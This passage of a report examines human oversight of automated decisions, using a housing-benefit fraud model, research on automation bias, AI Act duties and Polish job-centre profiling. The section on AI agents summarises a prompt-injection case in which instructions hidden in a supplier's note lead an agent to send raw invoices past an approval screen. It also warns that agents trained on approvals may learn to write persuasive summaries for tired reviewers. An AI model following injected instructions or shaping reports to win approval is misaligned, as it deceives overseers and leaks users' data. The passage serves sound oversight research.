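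| Review on appeal | No delay, but corrections can take months | 490 hours | Suspensions that households contest | Suspensions that nobody contests, and irregular claims that the agency pays |

Having a person approve every case would take about 240 full-time reviewers. It could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a backlog of payments awaiting approval would leave their rent unpaid.

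Reviewing flagged cases takes much less work, but the many false flags can wear reviewers down. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, past AI scanners and a second check by guards. The first explanation was human error. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* points out that the guards may have been tired or lost faith in a scanner whose alarms were overwhelmingly false. Such distrust is the reverse of automation bias, and the agency's reviewers could develop it too.

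A single watcher would see a new flag every 78 seconds, which is too little time to read a file but enough to notice that something has gone badly wrong with the wage feed. A sample can show what the model misses, provided the agency draws it from all claims and not just the flagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about 49 false flags and four missed irregularities. The later section on testing covers how large a sample must be. Appeals depend on people coming forward, and in this example 4,410 wrongly flagged households never do. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots also never made contact.

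### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Reviewing all 6,500 flags would occupy 15 or 16 people full time. If they clear half of the false flags, 2,450 wrongly flagged households still lose their benefit.

A reviewer who tossed a coin would also clear half the false flags, along with 800 of the 1,600 real irregularities. To know whether its reviewers do better than chance, the agency therefore has to count both the false flags and the real irregularities they clear.

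To save time, a manager might send human reviewers only the 2,500 flags the model is least certain about and order automatic suspensions for the other 4,000. Suppose 2,200 of the uncertain flags and 2,700 of the others are false.

| | Reviewers see all flags | Reviewers see the least certain flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 6,500 (4,900 false) | 2,500 (2,200 false) |
| Flags acted on automatically | None | 4,000 (2,700 false) |
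| Review time | 2,170 hours | 830 hours |
| False flags cleared, at one half | 2,450 | 1,100 |
| Households still wrongly flagged | 2,450 | 3,800 |

The change saves about 1,330 hours and adds 1,350 wrongly flagged households, or roughly one for each hour saved. Better reviewers could not make up for this, because even if they cleared every false flag they saw, 2,700 would remain, more than under the first arrangement.

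The scheme fails because two-thirds of the flags the model rates as most certain are wrong, and the cleaner's claim would probably be among them. Before relying on the model's certainty ratings, the agency would have to check their calibration. It would also need a law permitting the 4,000 automatic suspensions.

Sorting claims by how the decision would affect the household is safer. The system could automatically ask all 4,000 households for a payslip while it goes on paying them, and leave every suspension to a reviewer. If 1,500 of these claims still needed a person after the replies came in, reviewing them would take 500 hours, bringing the total to 1,330 hours, still well below 2,170. This only works if households that do not reply also go to a reviewer, because suspending them automatically would repeat the failure of Robodebt.

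### Whether adding a person improves the results

Experiments give some idea of what people contribute. Researchers often pool their results using Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Wilson and colleagues cite this review for the losses from combining people with AI. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was a little larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the agency's reviewers do. People working with AI still did clearly better than people alone (0.64).

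Whether people or the AI performed better alone had a larger effect. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 where people alone beat the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI alone beat people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

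A reviewer who sees only the doubled wage report is probably like the people judging hotel reviews. A reviewer who can call the employer can get information the model lacks, and so has a better chance of improving on the model's result. The agency could test this by giving the same set of past files to the model alone, to reviewers alone and to both together.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone (0.53) but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The new analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are probably the better guide to a risk score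 like the agency's. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so an average cannot predict what will happen in one office.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI produced an output and a person then made the final decision, so the evidence is mostly about that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better, but the comparison was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement. The agency could divide the work by having software compare pay dates while people telephone employers.

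The "better of the two" is a demanding standard, and it is sometimes the wrong one because the model alone is not an option where the law forbids fully automated suspensions. These experiments also do not measure whether anyone heard the claimant's side.

Adding a person to a system can make it more popular but less accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants could take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could change it.

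The option to change the model's recommendations raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66 to 73 per cent, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they changed those with the largest errors less often than the rest (60 against 64 per cent), and by smaller amounts.

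In Sele and Chugunova's 2021 experiment, the loss of accuracy was small, and the participants were not experts and had no information that the model lacked. An agency should still be careful about using its reviewers as an argument for the system, because staff and the public may accept a model because a person can correct it, even if the corrections make its results less accurate.

### Why the strengths do not add up

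Lawmakers fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap" when they put a person beside a machine and expect to get both the machine's speed and consistency and the person's flexibility and understanding of context. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both. The person slows the machine down and adds their own prejudices, while the machine's pace leaves the person no time to consider the context. Automation also changes the person's job. Before the agency bought its model, its staff decided claims all day and knew what an ordinary payslip looked like. Now they look for mistakes in the model's output, which is a different skill, and they get less practice at deciding claims.

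In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had found the new navigation system unreliable and ran it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed several safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault, then spent heavily on installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

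More human control made that ship harder to steer. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the person, the machine and the organisation as one system. Their warning means that an agency cannot work out how well its reviewers and its model will do together from how well each does alone. Some combinations do work, as the bird pictures show.

### A formal model of the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* offers a more exact way to describe how much a person can contribute. It borrows the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot calculate. An oracle machine can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the person is the oracle. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. The power to stop the program without any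 result does not count. This gives three types of loop:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real questions. A reviewer can stop a suspension or let it go ahead, but cannot change it. In mathematical terms the program computes a total function, with one fixed result for each claim, whoever the reviewer is.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. The reviewer chooses between paying, asking for documents and suspending. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
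- **Involved interaction:** the program can ask any number of real questions. It asks whether two wage entries cover the same month, the reviewer rings the employer, and the program recalculates and asks about the second job. This is a Turing reduction, which can solve more problems with the help of the same person.

The paper recommends that the law require at least endpoint action in high-stakes cases, and ideally involved interaction. Its categories help show what a reviewer can actually do, but "trivial" is a misleading word for the first, because the cleaner only needs someone to stop the suspension. The model measures a person's influence on the calculation, not how much protection a claimant gets.

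People also have limits that a mathematical oracle does not. In theory, asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions is nearly equivalent to asking for one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but no reviewer could use such a list. The paper therefore also lists five places where a loop can fail: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person and the outside circumstances.

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 involved most of them, although the alarm system used no AI. The system sent the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee who received it was working alone on their third day on the job. A guard had to check the attic, a climb of about six minutes, but went up into the building next door by mistake. The employee then rang a manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. French alarms do not call the brigade automatically, because the rules are meant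 to avoid false callouts. The brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

Requiring a person's approval was the wrong choice there because the fire spread while everyone waited, but it is right for a suspension because the household keeps its money in the meantime. An organisation should ask who a delay would harm before it decides where to require approval.

The three types tend to fail differently. Someone who only monitors is prone to fatigue and automation bias. Endpoint action depends on a single judgement, so a confusing screen can lead to a bad decision. Involved interaction gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but they tire, and a long exchange can make them seem influential even when their answers hardly affect the result.

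Involved interaction is also harder to trace afterwards. A log would show each question and answer, but perhaps not which answer led to the suspension, making it less clear who is responsible. The paper suggests that courts might share out liability, as British courts did when workers fell ill after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Involved interaction also takes time. At an hour a claim, using it on every flag would take the agency 6,500 hours a month, so the agency would have to keep it for the hardest cases.

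### Why approving each step fails for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, writing files and sending messages. Developers commonly have the agent ask its user for approval before steps that could do harm. If the agency used an agent to prepare its 6,500 flagged claims, and each claim needed 15 approvals, reviewers would face 97,500 requests a month. Even at 20 seconds each, these would take about 540 hours.

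People do not read requests carefully when there are many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

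Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. Still, people failed the check six times out of seven, and their performance would have to improve a great deal before anyone could rely on it.

Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents with access to users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance naming a script without showing what it would do.

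Even an attentive user can miss harm that no single step reveals. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine.

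They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the step | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the step | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

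People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. They also approved fewer with the summary than with the full log, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people who supervise agents all day get less practice at the work itself, so they gradually become worse at noticing mistakes in it. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions.

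Most of the proposals from 2026 would have people make fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval of single actions, batches, whole plans and whole sessions. People seem to pay more attention to plans, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of single requests, though plans may also need changing more often. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user has approved it. Approval for a whole session is the weakest form, because the user accepts actions that nobody has yet described.

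Other proposals sort actions by the harm they could do. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers. The agent carries out routine actions and logs them, announces medium-risk actions and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and waits for approval before high-risk ones. The middle tier is human-on-the-loop oversight, which works only if someone is watching the screen during the cancellation period.

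The guide also suggests that the system could learn to stop asking about actions that the user always approves. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The risk is that an agent that learned from tired users would ask for approval less often just as they stopped paying attention.

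*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. These two criteria can select different actions. In the benefit case, sorting by uncertainty let 2,700 false flags through because the model was confident about them, whereas sorting by impact would send every suspension to a reviewer.

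Mitchell and colleagues propose setting such limits in advance and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it. The agency's agent could then collect wage records, compare dates and draft letters without asking, but it would have no technical means of suspending a payment. The reviewer would get one finished file for each household instead of 15 requests. Anthropic has an automated check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

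## Giving the reviewer time, training and authority

Sending the cleaner's claim to a reviewer does little good if the reviewer has no time to ring the employer, or expects trouble for clearing a flag. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
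- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk, the available actions and their likely results.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of those actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

A reviewer who knows that the flag is false and wants to clear it still can't help the cleaner without the power to release the payment. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given job. The housing benefit agency has to settle that itself, perhaps like this:

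| Condition | What the agency provides | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Reviewers can clear a flag without a supervisor's signature | Whether 20 households that reviewers cleared received their money on time |
| Epistemic access | The wage report, the pay dates, the claimant's letters and a way to ring employers | Whether a reviewer can find out why the model flagged a claim while the inspector watches |
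| Self-control | A caseload that leaves time for calls and breaks | Time spent per file, especially late in the day and before deadlines |
| Fitting intentions | Targets that do not reward suspensions | Appraisal forms, bonus rules and each reviewer's decisions by group of claimants |

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), inspections could range from simple checklists to costly experiments. The checks in the table fall between the two.

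### What the conditions mean for the job

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for powers that reviewers cannot use in practice, such as a stop button that does not work. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

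A reviewer's self-control depends heavily on the employer. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later study based on design workshops, recommends stimulating work and some autonomy. The agency could have its reviewers spend part of each week on ordinary claims, which would also remind them what a normal payslip looks like.

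A reviewer's intentions are the hardest condition to inspect. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides every result that ranks a person of colour highly. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem, as when a personnel manager must correct unfairness in a hiring tool but also invite only the strongest candidates. A reviewer whose team has a savings target faces a similar conflict. Inspectors can check for such targets even though they can't observe intentions directly.

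Having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more careful. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if reviewers have to file a report only when they override the system, those who expect to struggle with the report may leave a wrong result in place. The agency could avoid this by asking for a two-sentence reason whether a reviewer confirms a flag or clears it.

Whether reviewers have enough time depends partly on how many flags they receive and how long each one takes. Suppose 1,400 of the agency's 2,000 monthly flags take 20 minutes each, and the other 600 need a call to the employer and take an hour, for a total of about 1,070 hours. Ten reviewers who each work 140 hours a month have 1,400 hours, which leaves about 330 for training, meetings and illness. If the director raises the number of flags to 3,000 without hiring anyone, the same mix of files takes 1,600 hours. Skipping a call saves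 40 minutes. The agency could still truthfully report that a person reviews every flag, but the reviewers would have to skip 300 of the 900 calls to finish, even if nobody fell ill or attended any training.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26

The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and training help with epistemic access. Support could include enough time and a quiet place to work. The phrase does not clearly cover intentions, so an agency could appoint well-trained reviewers with full authority and still reward them for suspending payments.

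The Act sets no maximum caseload either. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicates. The agency should therefore ask the software company how many minutes per file it assumed when it designed those measures.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If the agency has reason to think that the model endangers people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. A reviewer who has seen twenty doubled wages in a week may well be the first to suspect a problem of this kind. That reviewer needs a direct route to someone who can suspend the model, because nobody with that power would see a note in the claim file.

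Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make a decision about them. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must inform them and their representatives. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find that it has not been registered in the EU database as required.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties along with the other high-risk rules but did not reword them. It did weaken Article 4, which covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Article 4 applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Union explained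 in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the new wording. Organisations do not need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. But a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, so the regulator advises organisations to keep records of what they did.

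An agency can probably satisfy Article 4 by offering all its staff a suitable course. Article 26, however, requires the people it assigns to oversight to actually be competent, so a reviewer who took the course but still cannot read a wage report would not be enough.

### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the software used 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. If someone explained in their own words what was keeping them from finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. Each item scored between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital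 rights.

The first profile, with 2 to 5 per cent of people, was for those likely to find a job soon. About two-thirds were in the second, which gave access to the widest range of help. The third, with around 30 per cent, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

Clerks had the final say, but early statistics indicated that they rejected the computer's result in just under 1 case in 100. This was mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS describes the same fear among operators generally, particularly where the system might turn out to have been right.

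A rate of 1 per cent would be reassuring only if the software had nearly always been right, and there is good evidence that it was poor. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

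None of this shows how many of the other 99 results in each 100 were wrong. If the benefit agency's reviewers cleared only 1 per cent of the 6,500 flags in the previous section's example, they would help at most 65 of the 4,900 wrongly flagged households.

In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff apparently accepted results they did not trust, so automation bias does not seem to be the main explanation. A course on the limits of algorithms would have taught them little, but more time and a promise of backing from their supervisors might have changed what they did.

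The 1 per cent figure may also understate the clerks' influence. Practice differed between offices, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could presumably have changed a profile by choosing another of the 22 options, without recording an override.

The profiling law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the result or demand human intervention. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the more formal ground that parliament should have specified the data in a statute instead of leaving this to the government. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* reports that profiling had become a routine procedure by the time it ended in June 2019.

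### An experiment with hiring and banking professionals

Polish clerks hardly ever departed from the computer's result, but professionals in a 2023 experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, often did. This did not prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. Their work task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the borrowing task, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

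The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from an interview questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model, and 477 saw them from a generic one. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

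Without recommendations, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair recommendations removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias by nationality. The generic recommendations reversed the gender bias, leading the professionals to discriminate against women, and also led them to discriminate against Italians. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one.

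Participants did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. A slight influence can still change the overall result, because the generic group made 5,724 choices in total. A recruiter who often disagreed with the system could sincerely feel independent of it while the group as a whole moved in its direction.

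The researchers had also worried that prejudiced people might use a fair system as a baseline and adjust its results more precisely to their own taste. However, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair system neither strengthened nor restrained the effect of their prejudices.

Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain why a reviewer might go along with discrimination. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge the company's guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. An employer can also have a financial reason to prefer the discriminatory tool. In the hiring task, leaving out gender and nationality reduced the model's measured accuracy from about 91 to 84.5 per cent, although the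 researchers had no separate test data to confirm these figures.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research service's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The benefit agency could tell each reviewer every month which of their suspensions the tribunal had reversed. It should also instruct reviewers in writing to refuse an unfair suspension even if this costs money, because people who defer to company policy may then follow that instruction.

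A simulated task cannot show how the same people behave at work. The choices did not affect anyone's career or home, and no manager was watching. Participants could not ring an applicant or ask for references, so they could not judge someone's particular situation, which they considered their main strength. Twelve choices are also too few to show the effects of boredom or fatigue after a year in the job. Adding numbers poorly represents most work, and interviewees criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation can change the direction of people's bias, but it cannot be used to predict how large the change would be in a real personnel department.

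### Is professional expertise enough?

Judges have legal training, independence and the authority to decide, but Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing a high-risk decision support system is "too big" a task for them alone. Banks considers judges who review each output and choose whether to override, disregard or defer to it. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

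Both papers are legal arguments, so they do not measure how many errors judges catch. But the four conditions suggest why expertise falls short. Suppose a court uses software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A judge can depart from the score in one case but cannot correct the model. Like the agency's reviewers, the judge sees one file at a time, so could easily miss that the software overestimates risk for young men from one district.

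Expertise helps more with errors that are visible in a single case. In Sterz and colleagues' example, an experienced doctor is more likely to recognise a system's wrong diagnosis. But expertise does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch such errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

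The benefit agency could therefore keep its reviewers for individual files and have a separate team look for patterns across all of them, much as Baum and Laux recommend. That team would need the power to suspend the model, a power that Ofqual's advisory group lacked.

### What training can do

The most promising training method is to have reviewers practise spotting the system's mistakes. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at recognising them later, but the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. Practice material is easy to find for the agency's reviewers. A trainer could take 20 old files whose true outcome is known, include some with doubled wages or merged records, and discuss each answer afterwards. General lessons on how machine learning works would probably help less, because they do not show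 a reviewer what a faulty wage entry looks like.

Another kind of training is meant to develop moral judgement. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried it in three pilots in 2024, using a method inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants read about an AI system, noted what could go wrong and each chose the recommendation they thought most important. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without comment while the others wrote down what they heard. Next, each person picked someone else's recommendation. In the longest version, small groups then agreed on a shortlist.

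The first pilot lasted four hours and involved 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, who discussed an AI assistant that the company was building. The other two lasted 90 minutes each, one with 20 people at a research workshop and the other with 15 students. The employees rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 and how much the session stimulated ethical reflection at 4.2. The company used a report of the results in developing the assistant. At the research workshop, where the AI system was fictional, participants tended to fall back on standard phrases such as "human in the loop".

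These ratings show that people liked the exercise. Nobody tested whether they later caught more errors or treated anyone more fairly, and the researchers who designed the method also ran the sessions. The participants were also discussing a system's design, not deciding their thirtieth claim of the week. An agency might still find the method useful for a question its manual leaves open, such as whether to suspend a family's benefit in December over a missing form. But better judgement would do little to help the cleaner if the reviewer had no time to use it.

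### Who takes the blame

Suppose the director does raise the number of flags to 3,000. The cleaner's reviewer skips the call to the employer and signs the suspension letter, and the cleaner loses the flat. M.C. Elish describes the reviewer's position as a "moral crumple zone" as well as a "liability sponge". A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the system takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

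This blame is undeserved, according to Sterz and colleagues. They hold that a person is morally responsible for a result only if that person had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight, and the fourth is fitting intentions. If an organisation withholds any of the three, its reviewer is therefore both ineffective and not to blame. The organisation cannot consistently argue that the reviewer had no way of catching the error but should still answer for it. This applies to moral responsibility, and the law may divide liability differently.

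Overseers seem to sense when they lack a meaningful choice. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without one felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. An employer or a court could still blame them, however. Some overseers of faulty machines do share responsibility. The operator in Tempe could have watched the road, but she did not disable the car's emergency braking or give one employee the work of two.

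*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports limited evidence that oversight reduces the risks of AI but strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt it. An organisation can therefore benefit from adding a reviewer even if the reviewer does little to reduce the risks. Exploiting this is known as humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the "human in the loop" helps to train the system or to decide cases, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. They consider a claim of human oversight probable humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions.

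Wilson and colleagues also point to a legal incentive for companies to mention a person's involvement without being specific. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. The later section on testing discusses Ben Green's related criticism that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems.

The test is a little harsh on an organisation that has not yet measured its reviewers' effect, since they may still have one. But the organisation should not advertise its reviewers as a safeguard until it has confirmed that effect.

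Agencies should still name a responsible person. A household that has that person's name and telephone number can call to explain about the two months' wages. Robodebt's letters left the number off. A named reviewer who expects to give reasons may also examine the file more carefully. The named person need not bear responsibility alone. In Sterz and colleagues' account, the reviewer and the deployer are both responsible if both had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

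To make a reviewer's responsibility fair, the agency could adopt a few rules:

- Reviewers answer only for what they could have found out and changed in the time they had.
- The agency also names the people who set the number of flags, the caseload and the model's thresholds, and they answer for those choices.
- Nobody suffers for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong, and managers examine confirmed flags as closely as cleared ones.
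- A reviewer can mark a file "not enough time" or "not enough information", and the household keeps its payments until someone has dealt with it.

Under these rules, the director would have to answer for the cleaner's suspension if the reviewer skipped the call because they had 15 files to finish that day. The reviewer would have to answer for it if they had time to spare but did not open the payslip in the cleaner's file.

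## Showing the machine's result to the reviewer

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not open the cleaner's payslip if nothing on the screen gives them a reason to. On one possible screen, a red banner reads "High risk: income anomaly, 0.95", the cursor is on the "suspend" button, and the payslip is three menus away. Another screen, using the same data and model, shows the payroll entries with their pay dates and a question about whether the wages belong to one month or two.

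The screen's designer has to decide whether the reviewer judges before seeing the model's result, what form the result takes, how to express uncertainty, whether to add an explanation, and how much work it takes to disagree. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers interpret the output and remain aware of automation bias, but it does not prescribe a design. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, child protection and online experiments, so applying it to a benefit office involves some guesswork.

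### How far a wrong suggestion misleads experts

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned in the previous section. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and for each one saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

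| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that put the category too high, which is the medical equivalent of a false alarm.

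The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use. Despite these limitations, the effect is too large to dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size and duration seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

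### Call workers who caught wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare look at how professionals respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services. If the tool estimated a very high risk that a child would later have to leave home, it labelled the call "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to send it for investigation.

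Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which distorted some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Of all the calls labelled mandatory, workers sent 66 per cent for investigation, but they sent only 57 per cent of the calls given that label by mistake.

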